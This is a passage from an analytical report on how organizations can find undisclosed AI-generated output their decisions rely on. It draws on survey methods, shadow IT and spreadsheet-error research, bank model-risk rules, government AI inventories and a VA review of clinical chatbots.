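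An employee deciding whether to mention using a chatbot therefore has to weigh a certain loss of trust against a larger one that may never come. Suppose disclosure reduces trust in the employee by $d$, and exposure by someone else reduces it by $e$. Silence has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of exposure is below $d/e$. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, that threshold is 50%. This leaves out conscience and the risk of losing a job, but it suggests that fewer people will volunteer that they used AI where its output is hard to detect. The experiments do not show how many people actually stay silent.

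### Asking without learning anyone's answer

A *list experiment* lets researchers estimate how common a sensitive habit is without finding out who has it. They randomly split respondents into two groups and show each person a list of statements. Respondents report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week" and "I cycled to work last month". The treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one: "I have put AI-generated text into a work document without telling my manager."

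Suppose the control group averages 1.8 true statements and the treatment group 2.3. Because chance decided who got which list, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.8 in both groups. The remaining 0.5 must come from the statement about AI, so it is true of about half the staff:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}} = 2.3 - 1.8 = 0.5$$

Now suppose researchers ask a comparable group directly about the same statement, and 30% admit that it is true. The difference of 20 percentage points estimates the share of staff who use AI covertly and conceal it when asked.

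This works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the harmless ones, and if people count the extra statement honestly. They are least likely to do so when all five statements are true of them, because answering "five" reveals that the extra one is true. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that techniques for reducing social desirability bias can confuse respondents or make a subject seem more sensitive. A question that lists secret AI use alongside everyday activities such as cycling could plausibly do both.

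The main practical difficulty is sampling error. The harmless statements hide each person's answer by adding noise, and that noise carries over into the estimate. Its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the counts in each group and $n$ is the number of people in it. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1. The 95% margin is then about 20 percentage points either way, so the true share of covert users could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Asking 400 people directly would give a margin of about 4.5 points around the 30%.

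The estimate of concealment is just as noisy, at 20 points plus or minus 20, so a survey of this size could barely rule out that everyone answered the direct question honestly. Reducing the list experiment's margin to five points would take about 3,000 people in each group, which is feasible in a national survey or a very large agency but not in a department of 80.

### Users are not decisions

Even a perfect count of covert users would be a poor measure of how many decisions depend on AI, since many uses change no decision. Respondents can also report AI use that did influence a decision under a category that doesn't mention decisions. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 30% of judges used AI for legal research, but only 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". A judge who finds a precedent with AI and then rests a ruling on it could reasonably tick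 only "legal research".

Surveys also miss people who don't know their information came from AI. One of the judges reported using no AI tools but receiving research findings from a spouse who did. That judge knew where the findings came from, but others who receive information this way may not.

In the invented city from earlier, eleven people prepared the decision on home visits or voted on it: the analyst, the manager and nine committee members. If a survey had asked them whether they used AI for it, ten could truthfully have answered no. The result would have been 9% use, even though the decision depended on a chatbot's sentence. If the sentence had instead come from the consultancy's executive summary, all eleven could truthfully have answered no, and the result would have been zero.

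## What did earlier searches for unapproved software and faulty spreadsheets find?

Surveys record what people are willing to report, but two older lines of research examined the tools and files themselves. Both looked for homemade or unapproved tools that fed real decisions without much checking. Information systems researchers looked for shadow IT inside companies and followed what became of it. Another group opened working spreadsheets and counted the mistakes.

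### How much do IT departments miss?

Chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's IT, "vastly" underestimate how much shadow IT they have, according to *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 works. The claim appears in the review's introduction and cites a trade article, although *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes it as the review's conclusion. A TechCentral.ie article with the same headline as the cited one, *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports on a study by the network equipment maker Cisco.

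Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* reported that IT departments guessed their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while network data showed 730. Cisco sold the service that produced the data. The trade site CIO Dive gave another pair of Cisco figures, 91 and 1,120, and quoted an analyst at the research firm Forrester whose own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30–40%.

Some of the gap may come from counting different things. A network log can include a service that one person opened once, while an IT manager asked for an estimate probably thinks of services that people rely on. IT departments plausibly guess too low, but a seller's blog post is not enough evidence for a fourteenfold gap.

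The review helps explain why they would guess too low. Shadow IT never passes through the requests and approvals that an IT department sees. Klotz and colleagues also cite a finding that 80% of employees who violate IT standards don't know it. These employees could honestly tell a surveyor that they use nothing unapproved. Others keep quiet because their department depends on a homemade system and might lose it.

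### Starting from the work

Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2014), in *Managing Shadow IT Instances*, describe searches in three German and Swiss companies. They first reviewed existing company material, such as process manuals, software inventories and help-desk reports. Then, in interviews of one to two hours each, they asked the people who did the work about all the IT that supported it, and drew a map showing which tool served which step.

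| Company | What the researchers searched | Hidden systems found |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, 1,300 employees | Benefits statements | 6 |
| Engineering company, 47,500 employees | Order management in a manufacturing unit | 52 |
| Electronics manufacturer, 5,500 employees | Corporate marketing | 41 |

Each search took three to four months and covered a single process or department, so the companies as a whole probably had many more hidden systems. Because Zimmermann and colleagues give only totals, we can't tell how many systems the documents would have revealed without the interviews.

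The interviews did not require anyone to admit breaking a rule. An employee who explains how an order gets from the customer to the factory will probably mention the spreadsheet used along the way, whether or not anyone approved it. In the earlier example of the invented city, an interviewer could ask the analyst how 70 pages became one. The analyst would be more likely to mention the chatbot in answer to that question than to "Do you use AI?", for much the same reason that federal judges reported more use when a survey named the products.

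Organizations seldom shut down a hidden system without replacing it. The companies wanted to abandon none of the 99 systems that Zimmermann and colleagues studied. *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* (Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden, 2017) also covers three companies, which rebuilt the system or moved part of the work to the IT department in 62% of cases. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a study that followed 27 hidden systems in German and Swiss organizations. The organizations replaced eleven and shut down four without a replacement. The IT department took over four of the remaining twelve, and the business units kept eight.

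Companies often discovered hidden systems when they reorganized, upgraded their software or had problems with the systems themselves. At one reinsurer, for example, sales staff calculated damage ratios for new contracts with an unofficial tool that relied heavily on outside consultants, and the company replaced the tool when it switched to another version of Excel. However, the researchers could study only systems that someone was willing to discuss. Pasted AI text is also less likely to be discovered this way, because it stays readable after a software upgrade.

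### Workarounds as signs of unmet needs

People usually build or buy their own tools because the official ones don't do what they need. Klotz and colleagues found that 41% of the works they reviewed mention shortcomings of official systems as a cause, and 21% mention slow IT departments. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes how motives shifted from convenience to keeping the business running, and later to improving how the business works.

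If people use workarounds to fill gaps, an organization looking for hidden AI output might start with tasks that involve more reading or writing than staff have time for, including those where output has recently risen without extra people. The city's analyst, for example, had an evaluation too long to read before the deadline.

About half of the reviewed works used case interviews, which weakens the evidence for this explanation because people who have broken a rule have a motive to blame the official system. Klotz and colleagues also cite a study in which users and non-users of shadow systems found the official system equally useful. Providing a better official chatbot may therefore reduce hidden use without ending it.

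### How many spreadsheets contain errors?

Spreadsheet researchers have measured how often homemade tools are wrong, which shadow IT researchers mostly have not. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people each built a spreadsheet alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. People make mistakes at a similar rate, between 1% and 5%, when they write or calculate, so Panko attributes the errors to ordinary human fallibility rather than to the software.

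A small error rate per cell becomes a large one per spreadsheet because results depend on long chains of calculations. If each of $n$ cells has a chance $e$ of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$P = 1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 cells, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| Chance that a cell is wrong | At least one error in 25 cells | At least one error in 100 cells |
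|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

Business spreadsheets can be far larger than this. Hermans and Murphy-Hill assembled more than 15,000 of them from the emails of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. *Enron versus EUSES* (2015) explains that companies rarely agree to share their spreadsheets with researchers, but these became public in the legal investigation. Panko reports that 9,120 of the files contained formulas, in more than 20 million cells, or about 2,200 per file. Many of those cells hold copies of the same formula, so there are far fewer independent chances to make a mistake.

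The Enron files also show why email is worth searching. Employees had attached spreadsheets to their emails, so nobody needed a list of the company's spreadsheets to find them. A search of email can likewise find the long first draft of a memo after its author has replaced the copy in the official file.

Audits of spreadsheets in actual use confirm that errors are common. Panko combines several audits, published between 1995 and 2001, in which inspectors found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets, typically spending days on each. That figure may be too high for spreadsheets in general, because most of the inspectors worked for commercial auditing firms, whose clients may have sent them spreadsheets that were unusually important or already under suspicion.

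### What the errors did to the results

*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) examined how much the errors mattered. Volunteers at two consultancies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college provided 25 spreadsheets. Two researchers independently audited each spreadsheet, then discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Of 381 suspicious items, 117 were errors.

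For each error, Powell and colleagues corrected the cell, let the spreadsheet recalculate, and recorded how much the most important affected result changed. This is the dependence test from the start of this report, applied to a number. In 47 cases nothing changed, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. The other 70 errors changed a result. Most of the changes that the researchers could express as a percentage were under 10%, but four were over 100%, and the largest change in money was over $100 million.

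The $100 million is the change in one spreadsheet cell's value, and the study did not trace whether the numbers affected decisions. Some of the wrong results were no longer in use, and some builders already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was close enough. Of the confirmed errors, 40% had no effect on the result, so a count of errors overstates the number of wrong answers. A count of AI-generated passages in an organization's files would overstate its dependence on AI in the same way.

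The errors were also unevenly distributed. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had none, while two spreadsheets at one organization had 66 between them, more than half of the total. The formula above would not predict this. Powell and colleagues had earlier found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, and they asked the volunteers for spreadsheets with at least 250 formulas. At the lower rate, independent errors would leave only about 13% of 250-formula spreadsheets error-free, but they found no errors in 36% of the spreadsheets. Copied formulas and differences in skill probably explain much of the gap, though the inspectors may also have missed errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) criticizes the earlier study by Powell and colleagues for spending an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet.

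More important spreadsheets were not reliably better in quality. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would have been easy to spot and fix. Some of the worst calculated a financial firm's taxes, which ran to billions of dollars. An organization therefore can't assume that staff took more care over the decisions with the highest stakes.

### How many errors inspectors catch

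Researchers can measure precisely how well people inspect spreadsheets by planting errors and asking people to find them. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors caught about 60% of the errors on average, according to Panko. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In one of these studies, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers caught the three hardest, and none found all 14. In another experiment, experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors.

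Groups catch more errors than individuals do. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) puts the detection rate at about 80% when a group of developers checks a spreadsheet cell by cell, and calls the process exhausting and expensive. If a spreadsheet contains ten errors that are equally hard to find, a typical individual would miss four and a group would miss two. If the group's chance of catching each error is independent of the others, it will catch all ten only about 11% of the time.

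Building spreadsheets together also reduces errors. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) lists results from an experiment by Panko and Halverson in which students worked alone, in pairs or in fours. The share of wrong cells was 5.6% for students working alone, 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. But 64% of the spreadsheets built by groups of four contained an error, compared with 79% of those built alone.

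Omissions are particularly hard to catch because an inspector who goes cell by cell has no cell to check for what is missing. In one laboratory study that Panko describes, 31% of the errors were omissions. The sentence that misled the invented committee also came from an omission, because the chatbot had left out that admissions fell. A reviewer who read only the memo could have checked every word without noticing the omission.

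### A copied number at JPMorgan

In 2012, London traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost the bank at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee, which reported that March, both examined the spreadsheets behind the traders' risk figures.

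The office had to keep its "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day, below a limit. The office was over that limit in January 2012 and switched to a new model at the end of the month. According to the Senate report, the estimate immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and left the traders room to take on more risk.

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. The bank had reviewed and approved the model despite this manual process. The model also measured changes in rates incorrectly, because a formula divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result would be 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet would give 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%, making the market look half as volatile as it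 was.

The task force concluded that this error probably lowered the value at risk, but could not say by how much. The bank noticed the error only after it decided in May to stop using the model, when the losses were already public.

It is uncertain how much the error contributed to the losses. With a correct formula, the office might have stayed over its limit and had to reduce its positions in February. But the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate report, and managers might have tolerated this breach too. The new model was also supposed to give lower figures than the old one, so correcting the formula would not have undone the whole drop.

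### Where the comparison with AI output fails

JPMorgan's investigators could establish exactly what the faulty spreadsheet had done because its formula was still there. They could compare it with the correct formula and work out the direction of the error. Powell and colleagues also relied on having the formulas when they corrected a cell and let the spreadsheet recalculate. A sentence pasted from a chatbot comes with no formula that an investigator could check. Asking the chatbot again may not help, since it can answer the same question differently, and the company that runs it may have changed or withdrawn the model.

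A typed-in number is the closest thing in a spreadsheet to a pasted AI sentence. Powell and colleagues found that most of these numbers had no documentation and that there was "no practical way to check" them. Even the people who built the spreadsheets would have struggled to check them. The detection rates of 60% and 80% come from experiments in which inspectors had formulas to read, so we shouldn't expect them to hold for text without a known source.

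Powell and colleagues could also quickly recognize spreadsheets likely to contain errors by their chaotic layouts and by numbers typed directly into formulas. A language model's fluent mistakes have no such visible signs.

Human error rates do not carry over to language models. People get between 1% and 5% of simple steps wrong across many kinds of work, which is why Panko can predict how many spreadsheets will have errors. Language models' error rates vary far more, as the test with made-up species names showed. The formula still applies in principle, but for a summary of unknown origin, the error rate used in it would be a guess. For example, if each of 20 statements in a summary had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the summary would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

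AI text is in one respect easier to check than a spreadsheet, because a summary usually has a source and anyone who can read can compare the two. Even trained auditors found the financial firm's tax spreadsheets difficult to understand, whereas the city's analyst could have found the false sentence in an hour by reading the evaluation. But this check requires having the source, and the manager and the committee had only the summary.

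The two kinds of tool are now merging. In August 2025 Microsoft began testing a function called COPILOT in Excel, which sends a written request to a language model and puts the answer in the cell. A user could sort a thousand comments into complaints and praise by copying one formula down a column. The function makes it easy to do tasks like Justin Fox's review of humanities grants, in which he asked the same question about each of 1,162 descriptions.

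Microsoft advises against using the function for calculations, other tasks that require accuracy or reproducibility, or tasks with legal, regulatory or compliance implications. The same request can produce different results over time because Microsoft updates the underlying model. An auditor who opens a file may therefore see a different answer from the one a manager saw when approving the budget.

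The function still leaves better evidence of hidden AI output than a chatbot in a private account does. The request stays in the cell, so a search for the function's name can find every workbook that uses it. But Excel users can replace a formula with its current result, and they often do this before sharing a file. That removes the request and leaves the answer as ordinary text.

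## Why do official inventories miss AI output?

An inventory is an organization's official list of the models or AI systems it uses, with their purposes and owners. It will omit a chatbot that an analyst uses through a private account, and it can even miss most of the output from tools the organization bought and approved.

### How banks keep track of their models

Banks have the most experience with inventories. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The input could include people's judgments, but the output had to be quantitative. The definition therefore covers a formula that estimates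 a borrower's chance of default but not a memo that recommends the loan.

SR 11-7 required each bank to have someone maintain a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. People who had not built a model validated it by examining its theory and data, monitoring whether it still worked as conditions changed, and comparing its estimates with outcomes. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the validators looked for the reason.

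Validators need to provide the "effective challenge" that SR 11-7 asked for, which means critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough influence to get it changed. In the humanities grants case, Michael McDonald lacked that influence.

When several models use another model's output, an error in that output can cause errors that look tolerable in each model but are serious when combined. Suppose a bank's house-price forecast feeds two other models, which estimate how many mortgage borrowers will default and how much the bank will lose on each default. The correct estimates are 4% and 30%, for an expected loss of 1.2% of the money lent. An optimistic forecast lowers them to 3% and 20%, for an expected loss of 0.6%. Neither estimate is off by more than a third, but the expected loss is half what it should be. Validators can trace the error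 to the forecast only if the inventory records which models use it.

### What the 2026 US guidance leaves out

On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance still covers validation, effective challenge and the risks of linked models, but it narrows the definition of a model. A model must now be "complex", so simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets does not count, even though auditors have found errors there. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered.

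A chatbot used to summarize loan files was probably never a model under SR 11-7, since it produces text rather than quantitative estimates. But if a bank used a language model to score customer complaints from 1 to 10, the scores were arguably quantitative estimates. The new guidance covers neither use. It tells banks to use their own governance practices to choose controls for whatever it doesn't cover.

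The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice".

There is a reasonable case for leaving generative AI out. Validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but a summary has no single correct outcome, and the AI's supplier may change the underlying model between tests. However, CBA (2025), a trade group for consumer banks, had argued six months earlier that the 2011 guidance was still an effective foundation for managing model risk as banks took up AI, though it wanted the guidance clarified.

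In April the regulators also promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said this request for information would come "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed mainly at the AI that the April guidance leaves out. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "Super Intelligence". It suggests classifying AI by the potential consequences of failure, the authority a bank hands over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The framework also mentions a complete inventory and an owner for each use but sets no enforceable standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*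 (2026).

Looking at consequences is sensible, but they are easy to misjudge, as the OCC's own example shows. The OCC says that a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance" could carry less risk than a simple agent that can start payments. In the invented city, the chatbot only helped with internal drafting, yet the home visits ended because of a sentence it wrote.

Examiners are asking about AI despite the gap in the guidance. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tomolia, 2026) reported that questions about AI governance and suppliers had become part of every routine examination. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank may therefore have to describe its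 chatbots to an examiner even though the model guidance doesn't call for listing them.

### Broader definitions in Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, used a broader definition of a model in its 2023 statement SS1/23. The definition allows qualitative output, so a chatbot's summary could count. SS1/23 also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex decision rules that are not models but have a material effect on business decisions. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

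Canada's Guideline E-23, which the country's financial regulator finalized in 2025, explicitly includes AI methods and covers insurers as well as banks.

| Rules | Output that can make something a model | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 | Quantitative estimates | Not mentioned | Replaced in April 2026 |
| US, 2026 guidance | Quantitative estimates from complex methods | Out of scope | Not enforceable |
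| UK, SS1/23 | Quantitative or qualitative output | Covered if it fits the definition | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Any results | Covered along with other AI | Takes effect in May 2027 |

A broader definition helps only if someone recognizes that a use counts as a model and reports it. A British bank could list Copilot as one model, validate it on sample documents, and still not know that a lending team uses it to summarize applicants' letters.

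### What auditors found in government lists

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, which Congress backed with a law in 2022. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of them had given incomplete or inaccurate information. Two months later the GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, one of which was not AI.

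These audits mostly checked the entries agencies had made. An auditor can spot a blank field or a wrong label by reading the list, but needs other evidence to find a use that nobody entered.

The UK government has a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37%, or about 32, were already using AI. Thirty-three records looks low for the whole of government, although the two figures are not directly comparable because many AI tools don't need a record and one body may use several that do.

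An earlier British search started with important decisions rather than a particular technology. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding serious errors in its own calculations. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then asked departments to identify their "business-critical" models, those whose failure could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. His 2013 review found more than 500 and recommended that each have a named senior owner and suitable quality checks.

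Macpherson's question is a better starting point for finding dependence than "Which AI systems do you have?" because it makes departments consider the consequences of a wrong output. But it still relied on self-reporting, which works better for a model that a team spent months building than for a paragraph someone quickly got from a chatbot.

### Chatbots in the veterans' health service

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had approved its chatbots and encouraged staff to use them, but it could not tell which medical records the chatbots had helped to write. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General, examined VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose tools that staff may use with patient information.

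VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots, so the inspectors looked for indirect evidence. They found that VA's online discussion group about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Two employees had also built an application for sharing prompts, the written instructions that people give a chatbot. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing. These prompts show what some staff wanted the chatbots to do, but not how often anyone used them or whether a doctor relied on the result.

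Federal rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on matters such as health. VA applied this label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool it was piloting that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. VA therefore had to test the tool before use, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, train staff and increase human oversight. These requirements did not apply to VA GPT or Copilot Chat because VA did not label them high-impact, even though most of the clinical prompts had a similar function to the scribe.

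VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for the result. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot produces new text, such as a medical record entry drafted from a transcript. They also cited research on AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented material. Of those errors, 44%, or roughly one per 150 sentences written, were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The research did not test VA's tools, so its error rates may not apply to them.

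The inspectors then searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. Errors caused by the chatbots could have been reported without mentioning AI, because the form's list of causes did not include it and a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient. VA also had no label for AI-written records, so someone investigating a wrong dose could not look up whether a chatbot had drafted the note. The AI lead at VA's patient safety center told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

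The patient safety center had asked in 2025 to add AI as an option on the form but had not received a decision. It also had little contact with the teams promoting the chatbots. One AI leader said the policy was to minimize bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That has some merit, since a clinician who has just seen the patient is well placed to correct a draft note. But clinicians see only their own patients' notes, so they can't notice that the same prompt produces the same omission in fifty hospitals.

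The inspectors had issued an early warning in January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA responded by giving the patient safety center a seat on an AI committee and planning an AI category for the reporting system. In June the inspectors made three recommendations:

- The health service should define which clinical uses of general chatbots it permits and who oversees them.
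- It should evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chatbots.
- It should build AI risks into its patient safety programs and train staff to report them.

VA accepted the first in principle and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. Its plans include testing, monitoring and "transparency mechanisms", but it did not commit to labeling every AI-written record.

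The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They disclosed this in an appendix, where they said they had checked its output against the sources and that the use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's draft of a clinical note may not count as high-impact, because the next doctor will also consider the patient's symptoms and test results. But if the chatbot left out a drug allergy, that omission could still change the doctor's decision. An organization that investigates only high-impact AI will therefore miss some of the outputs its decisions depend on.

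### One entry, many uses

VA's difficulty came from treating a tool as if it had one purpose. A model of mortgage defaults does roughly the same job every day, so one inventory entry can describe it. Copilot Chat can correct an email and, an hour later, summarize a psychiatric history. An entry that reads "Copilot Chat, for general office work, approved" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the psychiatric summary. Even the 2026 bank guidance, which leaves chatbots out, warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk.

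Most inventories also depend on people reporting their own tools, and reporting can create more work for them. A manager who tells the AI office that a team drafts clinical notes with a chatbot may have to arrange tests, training and an impact assessment. If the manager describes the same tool as a writing aid, there may be nothing more to do. This can distort the inventory even when nobody lies, because the manager may sincerely regard the chatbot as a writing aid.

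Suppliers can make an accurate inventory entry out of date by changing the product. When the inspectors reviewed VA's chatbots, neither could search the web. VA later reported that web search was on in Copilot Chat. The product's name had not changed, but its answers could now draw on outside pages, which introduces errors that earlier testing would not have found.

AI built into existing software may never reach the inventory. A word processor, case management system or recruitment package that an organization approved years ago may gain a "summarize" button in a routine update. The 2022 law behind the US federal inventories excludes common commercial products with AI inside them from its definition of an AI system, and it lists a word processor as an example. This was a practical way to avoid listing every spelling checker, but the same exclusion could now cover a word processor that summarizes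 a 70-page evaluation.

An organization could keep its inventory current by listing uses of AI instead of products. Each entry would name the task, the tool, the decision that the output informs and the person responsible. An auditor who reads "Copilot Chat summarizes psychiatric histories before medication reviews" knows what to test. The organization could also require suppliers to announce new AI features before switching them on, and reopen the relevant entries after each announcement. This would be a lot of work, because a department with 2,000 employees might have thousands of small uses. It would probably have to start with those that inform consequential decisions.

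### Estimating what the lists miss

An organization can estimate how many uses of AI output it has missed by comparing two lists of uses that it compiled independently. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. A biologist marks 60 fish, returns them to the pond, and later catches 80 fish, of which 24 are marked. Marked fish make up 30% of the second catch, so the 60 marked fish are probably about 30% of all the fish in the pond, which would mean it holds about 200.

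Now suppose a survey finds 60 uses of AI in an agency, network logs point to 80, and 24 appear on both lists. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the lengths of the lists and $m$ as the overlap, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 80}{24} = 200$$

Together the lists contain $60 + 80 - 24 = 116$ different uses, so about 84 of the estimated 200 remain unseen. Because the overlap is only 24, chance affects this estimate considerably. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 150 to 245 total uses, or roughly 30 to 130 unseen.

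Software engineers have used the same calculation since the early 1990s to decide whether a program needs another inspection. Several reviewers read the same document or code separately. The more their lists of defects overlap, the fewer defects probably remain to be found. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues reviewed a decade of this research in 2004 and found that the estimates tended to be too low.

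They tend to be too low because some defects are easy for everyone to find. The simple formula assumes that a use on one list is no more likely than any other use to be on the second. In practice, a team that openly uses a chatbot at the office will probably mention it in a survey and appear in the logs, while someone who secretly uses a phone will do neither. Suppose the agency really has 300 uses, 100 of them open and 200 secretive:

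| Kind of use | Actual number | Found by survey | Found by logs | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Secretive | 200 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 80 | 31 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has risen from 24 to 31. The formula now gives about 155 uses, just over half the real number. It implies that 46 uses are on neither list, but the actual number is 191.

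We can write the bias as a formula. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the survey finds a particular use and $p_2$ the chance that the logs find it, with bars for averages over all uses. If the two searches are independent for each single use, then

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar{p}_1 \, \bar{p}_2}{\overline{p_1 p_2}}$$

When the uses that are easy to find with one method are also easy to find with the other, the average of the products exceeds the product of the averages, and the estimate falls below $N$. In the table, the fraction is about 0.52. Uses that neither method could find don't affect the estimate, so the agency could have another thousand of them and still calculate 155.

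The estimate will instead be too high if the survey mostly finds uses on phones and the logs mostly find uses on office computers, because the overlap will be small. It will also be too high if analysts fail to match entries that describe the same use. If they recognized only 18 of the 24 matches in the original example, they would estimate 267 uses instead of 200.

Matching is harder for AI uses than for marked fish. A log may show only that someone in the benefits office opened a chatbot, while the survey records that the office uses one to summarize medical letters. The agency has to decide in advance what counts as one use, perhaps one team doing one task with one tool, and collect enough detail to recognize the same use on both lists. The survey can't be fully anonymous, because its answers have to be linked to teams.

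It also helps to choose methods that fail for different reasons. An official inventory and a staff survey both depend on people's willingness to report themselves, so they are likely to miss the same uses. Network logs and interviews that follow a piece of work from step to step, like those in the German and Swiss studies of shadow IT, would make a better pair. With a third list, statisticians can estimate how strongly some of the methods overlap and partly correct for it, but they still have to assume something about the uses missing from all three.

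## What can device and network records show?

Computers automatically produce network logs and other records that can indicate AI use. Most organizations already hold several of these records, but often in different departments. For example, the security department may hold web logs, while finance holds expense claims.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic and domain lookups | A device contacted an AI service at a certain time | What the person asked, and what they did with the answer |
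| Sign-in grants to outside services | An employee gave an AI service permission to read work email, calendars or files | Whether the service read them, and for what purpose |
| Expense claims | Someone paid for an AI subscription | How they used it, and who uses free accounts |
| Installed software | An AI product is on a computer | Whether anyone uses it |
| Configuration files | Someone set up a program to reach a particular AI service | Whether the program ever ran |
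| Code that calls a model | What a program asks the model, and often where it puts the answer | Whether it ran on a particular case |
| Chat history from an approved tool | The exact question and answer, with the time | Whether the answer ever left the chat |

Web logs usually cover the most people. Before a browser opens a chatbot, the computer looks up the numerical address behind a name such as chatgpt.com, and a log of these lookups shows which device made each one and when. Encryption normally hides the conversation. Some employers decrypt staff traffic and could record the prompts too, although privacy law may limit this.

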